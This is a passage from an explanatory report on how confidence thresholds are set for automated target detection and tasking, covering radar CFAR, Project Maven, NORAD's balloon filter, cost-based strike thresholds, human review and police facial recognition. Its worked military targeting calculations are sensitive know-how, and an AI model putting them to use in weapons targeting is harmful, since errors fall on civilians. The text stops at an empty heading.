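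Uneven surroundings cause the rule's best-known failures. If one of the 16 reference cells contains another vehicle, with an echo 100 times as strong as the clutter, the mean rises about sevenfold and the cut-off rises with it, so one truck in a convoy can hide the next. Weinberg showed this loss in simulations, where a variant that used the second-strongest reference echo instead of the mean did better. The opposite error occurs at boundaries such as a coastline, where the cut-off can be too low. If the clutter in the tested cell is ten times as strong as that in half of its reference cells, a design rate of one false alarm in 10,000 becomes about one in 180. High-resolution radars created a further problem, because they receive strong echoes from the sea more often than the exponential model predicts.

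CFAR is also the standard first stage in software that finds targets in radar images of the ground, as El-Darymli, McGuire and colleagues (2018) explain in *Target detection in synthetic aperture radar imagery*. In theory, the best rule would compare how likely an echo is to come from a target and from clutter, and would account for how common targets are. Since nobody knows how common they are, engineers fix the false alarm rate instead. Many versions of CFAR contain no description of a target. They report any spot too bright to fit its surroundings, and later stages identify it.

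Engineers can set a neural network's floor in a similar way. They run the network on imagery known to contain no targets and find the score above which only, say, two detections per square kilometre remain. They have to repeat the measurement for new terrain, because a network's scores don't adjust to their surroundings as a CFAR cut-off does.

### Fitting the floor to the reviewers

A low false alarm rate can still produce too much work. A radar that scans every ten seconds, with ten false alarms per scan, produces 3,600 false alarms an hour. So the designer also has to consider how many detections people can check.

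Ish, Ettinger and Ferris (2021) modelled this problem for RAND, an American research organization, in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Intelligence Analysis*. In their model, an analyst receives more items than there is time to review, and software marks some of them as useful. The analyst reviews the marked items in random order and turns to the unmarked ones only after finishing those.

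In the paper's invented example, 10,000 images arrive each day and ten of them are useful. The analyst can review 100 images a day, so without software the analyst finds one useful image every ten days. The table compares two systems that could help.

| | 98% accurate system | 99% accurate system |
|---|---|---|
| Useful images marked, out of 10 | 6.2 | 1 |
| Useless images marked | about 200 | about 100 |
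| Useful images found in 100 reviews | 3 | 1 |

The first system is less accurate but three times as useful to the analyst, because about 3% of the images it marks are useful, compared with about 1% for the second. Accuracy is the share of all images that the software labels correctly. Nearly all the images are useless, so accuracy mostly measures how well the software rejects them, and software that marked nothing would be 99.9% accurate.

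The model also gives a rule for the cut-off. Let *c* be the share of all items that the analyst can review, *s* the share that the software marks, and *R* the share of the useful items that are in the marked pile. *R* grows as the software marks more. If it marks more than the analyst can review, the analyst finds

*R* × *c*/*s*

of the useful items. Marking still more would dilute the pile, so *R*/*s* would fall and the analyst would find less. If the software marks too few, the analyst finishes the marked pile and spends the remaining time on unmarked items. The share missed is then

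(1 − *R*) × (1 − *c*)/(1 − *s*),

the useful items in the unmarked pile multiplied by the fraction of that pile left unread. Marking more would move some of the best unmarked items to the marked pile and reduce the misses. The best cut-off therefore marks exactly as many items as the analyst can review.

This result holds only if each batch of items added by lowering the cut-off contains a smaller share of useful ones than the batch before. Most reasonable scores satisfy that condition. Ish and colleagues tried the rule on a text classifier, assuming a reviewer who could check 40% of the items. Depending on the cut-off, the reviewer would find anywhere from 40% of the useful items to nearly all of them.

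One advantage of this method is that nobody has to assign a value to a missed target. Ish and colleagues point out that the hours wasted on a false missile warning and the lives lost in an attack without warning are not measured in the same units. Their model treats the available review time as fixed and calculates how many misses remain. Commanders can then decide whether that number is acceptable or they need more reviewers. The cut-off has to change whenever the number of reviewers changes or they get other duties.

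Médecins Sans Frontières set a cut-off in much this way in Manila, where it used software to score chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis and sent people with high scores for a laboratory test. *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team started with a cut-off of 25, which matched its radiologists' referral rate of 35%. Within two weeks referrals reached 37.5%, and the team raised the cut-off to 28. Eight months later, 32.6% of people were being referred and 4.9% of everyone screened had a positive test. The team then raised the cut-off to 32, after which referrals fell below 25% and positive tests fell to 4.2% of those screened.

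For every 1,000 people screened, the last change avoided at least 76 referrals and came with about seven fewer confirmed cases. The team screened different people in the two periods, so the cut-off may not explain the whole drop. Anyone with symptoms such as a cough lasting two weeks got a test regardless of the X-ray score, so some people below the cut-off could still be diagnosed. The Stop TB Partnership, an international health organization, lists laboratory capacity among the factors to consider when choosing a cut-off.

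### Forty vehicles in 500 square kilometres

In this invented example, a model searches satellite images of 500 square kilometres containing 40 military vehicles. Two operators work an eight-hour shift and spend a minute on each detection, so together they can review 960. They recognize every real vehicle they look at and, as in RAND's model, choose at random among the detections on the screen.

| | Lowest floor | Raised floor |
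|---|---|---|
| False detections shown | 5,000 | 900 |
| Real vehicles shown | 38 | 32 |
| Precision | 0.8% | 3.4% |
| Vehicles found in 960 reviews | about 7 | 32 |

With the lowest floor, the operators review 19% of the boxes and find about 19% of the 38 vehicles. With the raised floor, they can review all 932 boxes with 28 minutes to spare. Raising the floor hides six vehicles that the model detected, but the operators find 25 more. If a third operator joined the shift, the team could review 1,440 boxes and should lower the floor again.

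At 3.4% precision, about 28 of every 29 boxes are wrong. That may be the best the two operators can get from this model, but checking so many wrong boxes is tedious and risks alert fatigue.

The 5,000 false detections amount to ten per square kilometre, the same as the published figure for Maven. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), The Economist's review of Manson's book, reports from the book that Maven was still making ten incorrect detections for every square kilometre it assessed, long after its deployment in Ukraine. The review gives no cut-off, date, sensor or type of object. The ten may include every false detection the models produced or only those that operators saw.

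Precision also can't be calculated from the rate alone, because it depends on how many targets there are. But the rate makes it easy to estimate the workload. If operators spent a minute on each false detection, 1,000 square kilometres would take them 167 hours.

### A balloon below the filter

Cut-offs on quantities other than a confidence score can have the same effect. In early 2023 a Chinese surveillance balloon crossed North America. NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command responsible for the continent's airspace, used "velocity gates" on its radars to discard slow-moving echoes. Scott Clancy, a retired Canadian general, explained in PBS's *U.S. reveals new details about flying objects* that unfiltered radar data can overwhelm operators, so they remove whatever does not fit the threats they expect.

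Nobody had expected a balloon, and General Glen VanHerck, who led NORAD, later told NBC News that the radars could pick it up, "but we were filtering out that data". According to notes on his briefing of 6 February 2023, four earlier balloons had approached or crossed the United States undetected at the time. The notes do not establish that the filter caused all four misses.

NORAD then changed the gates and began to see more small, slow objects. US fighters shot down three of them within days. Pentagon official Melissa Dalton said at a briefing on 12 February 2023 that the objects posed no military threat but could endanger civilian aircraft, and that nobody had yet identified them. A NORAD officer told Canadian members of parliament that the new setting had probably made those detections possible, but that it also risked more false contacts from birds and dust, according to the transcript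 on openparliament.ca.

The old filter removed many birds from what operators saw, but it also removed the balloons. With the new filter, objects appeared faster than anyone could identify them. A better threshold would not have solved this identification problem, because operators had no good way to check what they were now seeing.

### Why the system keeps what it hides

NORAD also went back through its old data after the balloon appeared. Dalton said the lessons might help the military re-examine earlier cases that people had overlooked. A later search is possible only if the system has kept the data it did not display. For an image detector, the log should include a small piece of the image as well as the score and location, because a reviewer cannot judge a detection without seeing it.

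A later search can find what the first look missed, because the searcher knows more by then. If a patrol finds a launcher in a barn, for example, an analyst can search the log for weak detections near that barn over the past month. A detection that scored 0.20 and meant little on its own may show when the launcher arrived.

Engineers also need the log for retraining. If they train a new model only on detections that operators saw and judged, it gets no examples of the targets the old model scored too low. *Point, click, destroy* reports that training one algorithm might take 10,000 accurately labelled images. When the Maven team tried to build a submarine detector, it found that the hard drives on the Navy's P-8 patrol aircraft were wiped after every mission, and it had to overcome some resistance in the Navy to get the data. In Bateman and Manson (2026), *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*,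 Manson says the early models in Ukraine were not adapted to snow or tanks, and the US military had companies retrain them overnight with new images, including some of the long column of Russian tanks heading for Kyiv.

Software can also use the weak detections immediately by joining them into a track. In Hendrix (2026), *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, Manson explains that the first Maven algorithms in Somalia assessed each video frame separately. A box would flicker on and off as the model detected an object in one frame and missed it in the next. The algorithms also picked up everything, which helps explain why the operators disconnected them. A higher floor would have removed some of the clutter but also made real objects disappear in more frames.

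A tracker looks for weak detections that recur in the same place or along a plausible path. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a real vehicle produces a weak detection in half of all frames, and a patch of empty ground does so in one frame out of 20. If the tracker reports only places with weak detections in at least four of eight frames, it reports 64% of the vehicles and 0.04% of the empty patches, compared with 50% and 5% from a single frame. The system can then score the track and compare that score with the floor. But if all the weak detections are deleted before the tracker runs, it can't combine them into a track.

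The calculation assumes that errors in different frames are independent. This is often nearly true of sensor noise, but the model can mistake a truck-shaped rock for a truck in all eight frames, producing a very convincing track. Moving objects are harder still, because the tracker has to decide which detections belong to the same object, and each false detection gives it another chance to link the wrong pair. NORAD faced this difficulty with the object it shot down over Lake Huron. Radar operators had lost a contact over Montana at dusk, after fighters had failed to find it, and hours later an intermittent contact appeared further east. VanHerck said at the briefing that the two were probably the same object, but that NORAD had not confirmed it.

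### What a random audit can find

The log lets a team check whether its floor is too high. In the 500-square-kilometre example, raising the floor leaves 4,106 detections in the log: 4,100 false ones and six real vehicles. Suppose an auditor examines 400 of them at random. On average, the sample contains

400 × 6 / 4,106 = 0.58 vehicles.

About 54% of such audits would find none. An empty sample is weak evidence of how many vehicles are in the log. Even if the log held 29, nearly as many as the operators see on the screen, about one audit in 20 would find none. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the six, the auditor would have to review about 1,600 items, more than both operators can review in a shift and a half. Even the audit of 400 would use over 40% of one shift's reviews.

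An auditor can find more missed targets by sampling more heavily just below the floor, where real targets should be most common. To estimate the total in the log, the auditor must then weight each vehicle found to correct for the uneven sampling. Some of the lowest scores are still worth checking, because a model that has never seen a certain type of vehicle may give it a score near zero. Auditors can also combine samples from similar shifts. Ten samples of 400 would contain about six vehicles on average, enough for a rough estimate if the weather, terrain and model stay much the same. Testers can also insert images with known answers, so they don't have to search for rare targets.

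An audit of the log would not find the last two of the 40 vehicles, because the model did not detect them at any score. To find them, someone would have to search the original images or get information from another source.

### Different floors for different objects and places

A single confidence floor for all target types gives a missed truck the same weight as a missed missile launcher. Ish and colleagues acknowledge a similar simplification in their model, which counts every item as either useful or not, although one report may be critical and another only informative. A team that can review 960 detections per shift could lower the floor for launchers, accept 200 more false launcher detections, and raise the floor for trucks enough to remove 200 truck detections. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many more launchers the operators would find and how many more trucks they would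 miss.

A low floor may matter most for the objects nobody wants to attack. *Point, click, destroy* describes American forces preparing a drone strike when an analyst noticed a shepherd walking into view. The analyst had taken 40 seconds to spot him. When the team later ran Maven on the same video, it detected him in less than a second. However fast it was, Maven would not have shown him to the operators if his score had been below the floor. Near a planned strike, a false "person" detection distracts the operators for a moment, but hiding a real person could lead to a death.

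The right floor also depends on where the models are used. According to the same review, models with a 70% success rate in Afghanistan had only a 30% rate in the Philippines, where people stood out less against the green jungle. If confidence scores also fell, a floor chosen in Afghanistan would hide many more people in the Philippines. Lowering it would reveal some of them but also add false detections, and the team might need more reviewers to find as many people as before.

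Manson told Bateman that people planning for a war in the Pacific expect to tolerate more error at sea than on land, and certainly more than in a city full of civilians. They argue that most civilian ships would have had time to leave the area. This argument applies to the decision to attack, which requires stronger evidence in a city. The detection floor only controls what operators see, and the presence of civilians is a reason to show operators more detections.

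Each separate floor needs its own labelled data. Twenty classes and ten kinds of terrain would require 200 floors, some for combinations with hardly any labelled examples. Separate floors can also fail when the model misclassifies an object. If it calls a launcher a truck, the system applies the higher truck floor and may hide the launcher that the lower floor was meant to reveal.

### The case against a hard floor

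A hard floor treats scores of 0.299 and 0.301 very differently, although the evidence for them is almost the same. One alternative is to show operators a list sorted by score and let them work down it until they run out of time. RAND's result depends on the analyst choosing at random among the marked items, which Ish and colleagues say does not happen in practice. In the 500-square-kilometre example, operators with a sorted list would find the same 32 vehicles in their first 932 reviews, even with the lowest floor. They would then spend the remaining 28 reviews on the next-best detections, and on a day with fewer detections they could go further down the list without anyone changing a setting.

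Sorting works best when detections arrive in batches, as they do with satellite images. A guard watching live video can't wait until the end of the shift to learn which alarm had the highest score. Ish and colleagues say their own model does not suit warnings that arrive one at a time. Live systems therefore need a cut-off for interrupting the operator, even if detections below it remain available in a list.

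A separate floor for each sensor could also remove weak detections that, combined, would make a target probable. Suppose one patch of ground in 1,000 holds a launcher, and a faint radar detection is 50 times as common over a launcher as over other ground. After such a detection, the probability of a launcher is about 5%. If a camera independently provides evidence of the same strength, the probability rises to about 71%. The system can avoid losing these detections by combining the sensors' evidence before applying the floor.

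People may also assume that an empty screen means empty ground. A display could reduce that risk by showing how many detections it is hiding in each area and by letting an operator lower the floor for one valley without cluttering the rest of the map, though the operator would still have to think of looking there. In Defense One's *AI is helping the Pentagon go from finding targets to predicting threats*, NGA's Vice Admiral Whitworth said that the threats his analysts might miss keep him awake. The agency wants future versions of Maven to flag anomalies, such as a truck in an unexpected place or a weapons facility that has suddenly become busy. Such a truck could score 0.95 and still go unnoticed among hundreds of others, because the floor filters detections by how much they resemble a truck, regardless of whether a truck belongs there.

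## How is the threshold for tasking set?

A detection that passes the confirmation threshold may send an aircraft or a weapon somewhere, so the right setting depends on the consequences of acting on a false detection and of failing to act on a real target. A team can't set this threshold by counting how many boxes its operators have time to check, as it can with the detection floor.

### Weighing a false tasking against a miss

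Let *p* be the probability that a detection is a real target. Acting on a false detection costs *F*, and failing to act on a real one costs *M*. Both are losses compared with the right decision, which costs nothing. On average, acting costs (1 − *p*) × *F* and holding back costs *p* × *M*, so acting is the cheaper choice when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

The table applies this rule to three actions. The costs are invented, and the unit is one wasted camera flight.

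| Action | Cost of a false tasking | Cost of a miss | Act above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send a drone with a camera | 1 | 4 | 0.20 |
| Send a patrol | 6 | 4 | 0.60 |
| Fire a weapon | 396 | 4 | 0.99 |

A single threshold of 0.80 would be wrong for every row. It would block camera checks on detections that warrant them, and it would allow a strike at a probability of 0.80, where the expected loss is 79 for firing and 3 for holding back. A gate that controls several kinds of action therefore needs a separate threshold for each.

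The rule also gives the ratio of harms that a threshold implies. A threshold of 0.80 makes sense only if a false tasking is four times as bad as a miss. The ratio is nine at 0.90 and 99 at 0.99. Anyone who sets a threshold for strikes is therefore assuming how much worse it is to hit the wrong object than to miss a target, even if they never considered the ratio.

The *p* in the rule has to be the actual probability that a detection is a target in the place where the system is working. A raw score of 0.90 can correspond to a probability of 8% where targets are rare, as the earlier correction for prevalence showed. The harm from a miss also changes with the situation. A parked truck will probably still be there tomorrow, so if waiting reduces that harm from 4 to 0.4, the strike threshold rises from 0.99 to 0.999. The rule only weighs harms, so it can't make an unlawful attack lawful at any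 probability.

### The option to look again

Operators can often do something between acting on a detection and ignoring it. C. K. Chow analysed a similar choice in work on character recognition published in 1957 and 1970. A machine that reads printed characters can either guess a character or pass it to a person, which engineers call the reject option. If a wrong guess carries a penalty of 1 and a rejection carries a penalty of *d*, Chow's rule is to guess only when the most likely answer has a probability of at least 1 − *d*. With *d* at 0.1, that probability must be at least 90%.

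The same reasoning gives two cut-offs when the two kinds of error have different costs. Suppose a further check costs *d* and always settles the question. Ignoring a detection is then better than checking it if *p* is below *d*/*M*, and acting at once is better than checking if *p* is above 1 − *d*/*F*. Between those values, checking is best.

If the check is a glance at a recent radar image of the same spot and costs 0.2 on the table's scale, an operator should ignore detections below 0.05 and fire without checking only above 0.9995. The table's strike threshold was 0.99 because the only alternative to firing was to do nothing. When a check is available, firing at 0.99 without checking has an expected cost of 4, twenty times the cost of the check.

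In practice, checks take time and are sometimes wrong. If a launcher may fire within the minute, waiting for another image can do as much harm as missing the launcher, so the middle range of confidence scores that justify another image shrinks or disappears.

### What a sign-off is worth

In Chow's scheme the machine acts alone once it is sure enough, whereas a military gate also puts a person above the upper cut-off. The earlier test of whether that check is worthwhile used the share of errors a reviewer catches. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, writing about software that reads invoices and bank statements, uses the errors that remain after review instead. Review is then the cheaper choice when

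probability of being correct < 1 − residual error after review − (cost of review / loss from an error).

Suppose 80% of proposals are correct, review leaves 5% of decisions wrong, and the burden of a review is a hundredth of the harm from an error. The right-hand side is then 0.94, which is above 0.80, so review is worthwhile.

If the reviewer accepts everything, the residual error stays at 20% and the condition becomes 0.80 < 0.80 − 0.01, which is false. It would be false at any other starting accuracy too. Such a reviewer produces a record of a check but otherwise adds only delay and salary costs.

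Review can even do harm. If it always left 5% of decisions wrong, it would make a set of proposals that was 99% correct worse, because reviewers would be rejecting real targets. For a targeting gate it helps to keep the two kinds of mistake apart. Let *k* be the share of false proposals that the operator catches, *w* the share of real ones that the operator wrongly rejects, and *h* the cost of one sign-off. The sign-off pays when

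(1 − *p*) × *k* × *F* > *p* × *w* × *M* + *h*.

With *p* at 0.80, *k* at 0.70, *w* at 0.05 and *h* at 0.2, the right-hand side is 0.36. For a strike, the left-hand side is 55, about 150 times as large, so the sign-off is worthwhile. For a camera flight, the left-hand side is only 0.14, so the operator would do better to let the drone fly without sign-off.

The best threshold also depends on how well operators check proposals. If they catch 90% of false proposals, wrongly reject none and add almost no cost, only a tenth of the false proposals lead to a strike. The effective cost of a false proposal drops from 396 to 39.6, and the best threshold for proposing a strike drops from 0.99 to 0.91. A designer could reasonably choose 0.91 on that basis. But if operators later start approving by habit, the same threshold becomes far too low, because the system will strike at probabilities as low as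 0.91, where the expected cost of firing is ten times that of holding back. Anyone who lowers a threshold because people check the results should therefore keep measuring how many errors those people catch.

### Choosing both cut-offs within a review budget

*A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) describes a method for setting the two cut-offs together. As in the business software described earlier, people review only the items between the cut-offs. The user states how many items people can review, and the method searches for the best pair of cut-offs within that limit. The US Air Force Research Laboratory sponsored the work, but the paper discusses mainly civilian applications, such as fraud detection and matching duplicate records.

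If the aim is to get as many decisions right as possible, people should review the items whose probability *p* of being a target is closest to 0.5, because the software is most likely to be wrong about those. Its best guess is wrong with probability *p* or 1 − *p*, whichever is smaller. If the aim is instead a high F1 score, which combines precision and recall, the best single cut-off is half the highest F1 the system can reach. That cut-off is never above 0.5, and the items most worth reviewing may lie unevenly around it.

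Muric and Minton simulated 10,000 items at a time, with 900 pairs of cut-offs and three patterns of scores: mostly high, mostly low, and an even mixture of both. With the even mixture and a budget of 20% of the items, the best F1 was about 0.93. More review helped, but by less and less, as precision rose steeply with the first few reviews and then levelled off, while recall climbed more slowly. On scores from the company's own record-matching software, which assigned high confidence to most answers, F1 exceeded 0.985 with under 3% of the items reviewed. Because there were no correct answers to compare with, Muric and Minton calculated that F1 by treating the scores as accurate probabilities, so it would look just as good if the software were overconfident.

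The method assumes that scores are calibrated and that reviewers never make mistakes. Muric and Minton acknowledge both assumptions and recommend checking calibration first. The second assumption is more serious for targeting. In the simulations, every reviewed item ends up correct, so extra review can only help, and the simulations cannot include a reviewer who accepts everything.

The formal objective is also flawed because it counts only true positives, whether a person or the software accepted them, so it would be highest if the software accepted everything automatically. The F1 results avoid this problem because false positives lower F1. The paper notes that a user could assign a separate penalty to each kind of error, but it doesn't pursue that version.

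With separate costs, a perfect review of a detection saves (1 − *p*) × *F* or *p* × *M*, whichever is smaller. The saving is largest where the two are equal, which is at *p* = *F* / (*F* + *M*), the threshold from the cost rule. For the strike in the table, that is 0.99. So although office reviewers are most useful on cases near 0.5, the same calculation shows that targeting reviewers are most useful on detections that look almost certain.

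### Second looks in the middle band

In the invented search of 500 square kilometres, the raised floor left 932 detections on the screen, 32 of them real vehicles. Suppose 20 real vehicles and 5 false detections pass a confirmation threshold of 0.80. The other 907 detections stay in the middle band, and 12 of them, about one in 76, are real vehicles.

If the threshold of 0.80 also applies to cameras, operators can't send a drone for a closer look at these detections, and a real vehicle stays below the threshold until it happens to move into better view. A separate threshold of 0.20 for camera flights lets operators check any detection that scores at least that high. Suppose 30 of the 907 detections reach it, and 9 of those are real.

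Suppose a drone with a thermal camera now visits all 30 detections and reports a vehicle at 80% of the real ones and 5% of the false ones. On average, it confirms 7.2 real vehicles and about 1 false detection, a precision of 87%. The system can then propose about 27 real vehicles instead of 20, but this takes 30 flights.

A positive report is 16 times as likely over a real vehicle as over a false detection (0.80 divided by 0.05), so it multiplies the odds by 16. For a detection at 0.20, it raises the odds from 1 to 4 to 4 to 1, a probability of 0.80, which just reaches the confirmation threshold.

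This calculation assumes that the thermal camera's errors are independent of the first sensor's. Suppose that 10 of the 21 false detections are farm machines of about the right size, with warm engines, and both sensors mistake them for military vehicles every time. The second look then confirms 7.2 real vehicles and 10.6 false detections, so precision is 41%. Software that still multiplies the odds by 16 would give every confirmed detection a probability of at least 0.80 and propose them all. Adding another thermal camera with the same weaknesses would make the result slightly worse, because it would confirm all ten machines again and miss a few more real vehicles. Only a different kind of information would help, such as a report that it is harvest time and the machines belong to a nearby farm.

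*AeroBelief* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested repeated looks by one sensor in simulations of a drone searching for a target. When the drone confirmed a target after a single positive observation, 30.42% of 4,320 searches ended in a false confirmation. A stricter rule required two positive observations of the most likely spot and a calculated probability of at least 95% that the target was in view. Under this rule, false confirmations fell to 0.67%, but the average search took 26 observations instead of 18.

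Those errors were independent from one observation to the next. In a separate test, Li and colleagues simulated a fault that made the first eight observations positive in 128 searches with no target. The drone still needed two positives and a probability of 95% to confirm a target, but it did so in 57 of the searches. Adding a negative-control probe, a check intended to expose false positives, reduced these false confirmations to zero. In ordinary searches with a real target, the probe also reduced confirmations from 1,230 to 1,131 out of 1,728, and the drone needed more observations.

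### Picking a number that looks cautious

Developers sometimes set a threshold by trial instead of calculating it from costs. Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya (2026), in *RobustDefect-LLM*, built a prototype that sorts photographs of steel surfaces into six kinds of defect and sends a case to a human inspector if the model's confidence is below 0.90. They chose 0.90 by trial during development, without a systematic search, because they wanted a cautious setting.

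They tested the system on 270 photographs from a public collection. The model was wrong about two, and the threshold would have sent both to an inspector, along with 235 that the model got right. Only 33 photographs (12%) would have gone through automatically.

Both errors had scored below 0.60, as had only 12 other photographs, so a threshold of 0.60 would have caught them with 14 checks instead of 237. Adopting 0.60 for that reason would be unwise, because it fits the threshold to two known mistakes and the next one might score 0.70. Between 0.60 and 0.90, the model's average confidence was 80%, yet it was right about all 223 photographs. It was probably underconfident, and recalibration might have spared the inspectors a lot of work.

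The 33 automatic decisions were all correct, but that is weak evidence of safety, because the 95% confidence interval for their accuracy runs from 89% to 100%. Under Lonkar's formula, a tester needs about 2,995 error-free cases to show with 95% confidence that errors are rarer than one in 1,000, and 299 to show that they are rarer than one in 100. The search in the running example produces 25 proposals per shift, so a team would need 12 shifts of flawless proposals to support a claim of 99% precision, and it would have to check each one against ground truth. The result would also apply only to similar conditions. In the steel study, mild blur, noise and changes in brightness reduced accuracy from 99% to 88%, and stronger ones reduced it to below 40%.

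Astronomers searching for faint objects beyond Neptune set their cut-offs more systematically. In *Moving object detection from multi-depth images with an attention-enhanced CNN*, Shibukawa, Yoshida and colleagues (2025) tried many pairs of cut-offs on 3,015 images and compared the error rates and the work left for people. They chose 0.25 and 0.41. People check the images that score between these values, about 19 images or 0.63% of the total, and the software decides the rest. The reported error rates were 0.08% for images with objects and 5% for images without. The team measured these rates on the same images it used to choose the cut-offs, so the results would probably be somewhat worse on a new night's images.

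### A threshold that police raised and then lowered

British police can compare a picture of an unknown suspect, such as a CCTV image, with about 19 million custody photographs. The software returns possible matches that score above a threshold. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of independent tests by the National Physical Laboratory, a trained user and an investigator must both examine each match and look for other evidence before anyone acts.

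Police chiefs learned in September 2024 that the software was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 or under. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. It reversed the decision the following month, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. Wilding and Boffey revealed the reversal in December 2025 in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. They cite council documents showing that the higher threshold cut the share of searches returning a possible match from 56% to 14%.

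Police make about 25,000 of these searches a month, so the difference would be roughly 10,500 searches a month that return nobody. We can't tell from the two percentages how many of the lost matches were correct. The Home Office says that at the setting police use, the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches if that person's photograph is in the database. That figure is recall, so it doesn't count the innocent people who appear in the results. At some settings, the laboratory found false matches almost 100 times as often for Black women as for white women. A match at a given score was therefore probably less likely to be right if the picture showed a Black woman, so the risk at a single threshold differed between groups.

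One defence of the lower threshold, under the cost rule, is that a possible match is only a lead and is easy to check. This holds only if investigators treat matches as leads. Police inspectors found in November 2026 that some did not know they had to, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's report. Some investigators did too little checking before they acted on a match, and in a small number of cases officers relied on the match so heavily that they took inappropriate action. In such cases, police are using a threshold suited to an easy check for actions with more serious consequences. The police chiefs' documents recorded no wrongful arrests from these searches as of November 2025, although nobody knows how many people officers questioned by mistake.

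Live facial recognition, which scans passers-by for people on a watchlist, can lead to a stop within minutes. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, reports that some police systems disregard scores below 0.6. With that setting, 2,067 of the Metropolitan Police's 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 were correct, a precision of 99.5%. The same threshold may not suit the custody search, because different products calculate their scores differently. Even rare errors matter to the people they affect. Shaun Thompson, a campaigner against knife crime who is suing the Metropolitan Police, says officers detained him for 30 minutes after a false match.

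### Who should own the number

The police forces that wanted more leads got the threshold lowered, while the people at risk of a false match had no say and did not know about it. The ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) calls it "disappointing" that nobody had told the data protection regulator about the bias, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and the police. Brian Plastow, Scotland's biometrics commissioner, said police in England and Wales were "really just marking their own homework" when they made claims about accuracy, as quoted in Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition*. The government now plans a law on police use of the technology and an independent body with powers to enforce standards, according to the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement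 use of biometrics* (2026).

A military commander is in a similar position to those police forces. If a missed launcher fires, the commander's own troops suffer, but the harm from a false tasking often falls on strangers. Commanders may therefore be tempted to lower the threshold when there are too few proposals. Israeli officers have described such pressure over the cut-off in Lavender, a system that scored people in Gaza as suspected militants.

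The cost rule suggests a way to divide the job. Developers and testers can estimate how often detections at each score are correct, but they have no authority to decide how much a wrongful strike matters. Commanders can judge the military cost of a miss. Someone outside the operation could set a maximum error rate before anyone sees the results. Lonkar proposes this for financial documents. Under the proposal, a system doesn't qualify to work unsupervised if no threshold keeps its errors within the agreed limits, and nobody may relax the threshold after seeing the test errors. If the police chiefs had set a maximum rate of false matches for each group in advance, the complaints about lost leads would have been a reason to replace the software, not to restore the old setting. The Home Office has since arranged to replace it.

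Others want commanders to be able to adjust the level of checking for each mission. In *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*, a US Army War College paper, Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff argue that acceptable risk is the commander's decision. They consider a fixed threshold too rigid. If it is too high, detections pile up awaiting analysts' review, and if it is too low, errors get through. They also doubt that a commander could translate risk tolerance into a confidence score, so they propose a risk-tolerance dial instead.

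A controller combines the risk tolerance set on the dial with the model's confidence in each detection. It sorts both numbers into overlapping categories of low, moderate and high. In the paper's example, a risk tolerance of 33 out of 100 is half low and half moderate, and a confidence of 66 is half moderate and half high. Four of the controller's nine rules apply, each with a weight of one quarter, and the controller averages their results into a number from 0 to 1. If the result is above 0.75, people verify every stage of the targeting process. Below 0.25, the software runs every stage except the last, in which a person always decides whether to authorize the attack. Between the two, people step in when the model's confidence or the estimated risk of unintended harm fails a set test.

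Lowrance and colleagues leave experiments with the design to future work. The overlapping categories reduce the effect of small differences in the score, but the design still has hard thresholds elsewhere on the scale, at 0.25 and 0.75. It also treats the model's confidence as a probability, so an overconfident model would get less human checking when it needed more.

The dial also combines two different reasons for accepting risk. Lowrance and colleagues expect a commander to accept more risk in open terrain, where a false tasking is less likely to hurt civilians, and when friendly troops are about to be overrun, which raises the cost of a miss. If the cost of a miss in the table rose tenfold, the strike threshold would fall from 0.99 to 0.91, even in a crowded city. A commander who had to state the two costs separately would leave a record that others could question later. A dial set to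 "high" doesn't show whether the commander thought the area was empty or the troops were in grave danger. That setting also removes the earlier human checks, so the officer who authorizes the attack may be the first person to examine the detection, at the point in the battle when there is least time to do so.

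## What do law and military policy require before action?

An officer who authorizes an attack has legal duties that a high confidence score does not remove. The most important are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that extends the Geneva Conventions. More than 170 states have joined it. The United States has not, but it accepts many of the same duties as customary law, which also binds states that have not joined the treaty.

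### Verify first, then resolve doubt

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires anyone who plans or decides on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective. They must call off the attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military. Under Article 50, an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one. Article 52 creates a similar presumption for objects that normally have a civilian use, such as homes, schools and places of worship.

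No confidence score ends the duty to verify a target. If a model scores a parked vehicle at 0.97 and a drone could take a closer look within five minutes without military disadvantage, Article 57 calls for the closer look. If the vehicle is a launcher about to fire, a closer look may not be feasible, and the officer has to decide on the available evidence. The earlier cost calculation led to much the same conclusion.

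When Britain ratified the protocol in 1998, it defined "feasible" as what is practicable in the circumstances at the time, both humanitarian and military. On that definition, better tools can make more checking feasible. The Pentagon's AI chief testified to Congress in May that AI had helped cut the time needed to synchronize targeting in the Middle East from weeks to hours (Stanley, 2026). Staff can use some of the time saved to compare an old database entry with a recent satellite image.

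The duty to verify targets also covers work done long before the sign-off. In 1999 NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, having mistaken it for a Yugoslav arms agency. A committee advising the prosecutor of the UN war crimes tribunal for Yugoslavia called the duty "high but not absolute". It said commanders must set up an effective system for gathering and evaluating intelligence, but it did not hold the aircrew responsible for being given the wrong target. The outdated record of the school in Minab raises a similar question about whether intelligence was properly gathered and evaluated.

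The Pentagon's Law of War Manual used to say that customary law does not presume anyone to be a civilian, but the July 2023 revision tells commanders to presume that people and objects are protected from attack unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. It does not specify what level of certainty "indicates" requires. Britain accepts the protocol's presumption that a person is a civilian only where "substantial doubt" remains after an assessment of the available information, and says that the presumption does not override a commander's duty to protect their troops.

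### How certain is "reasonable certainty"?

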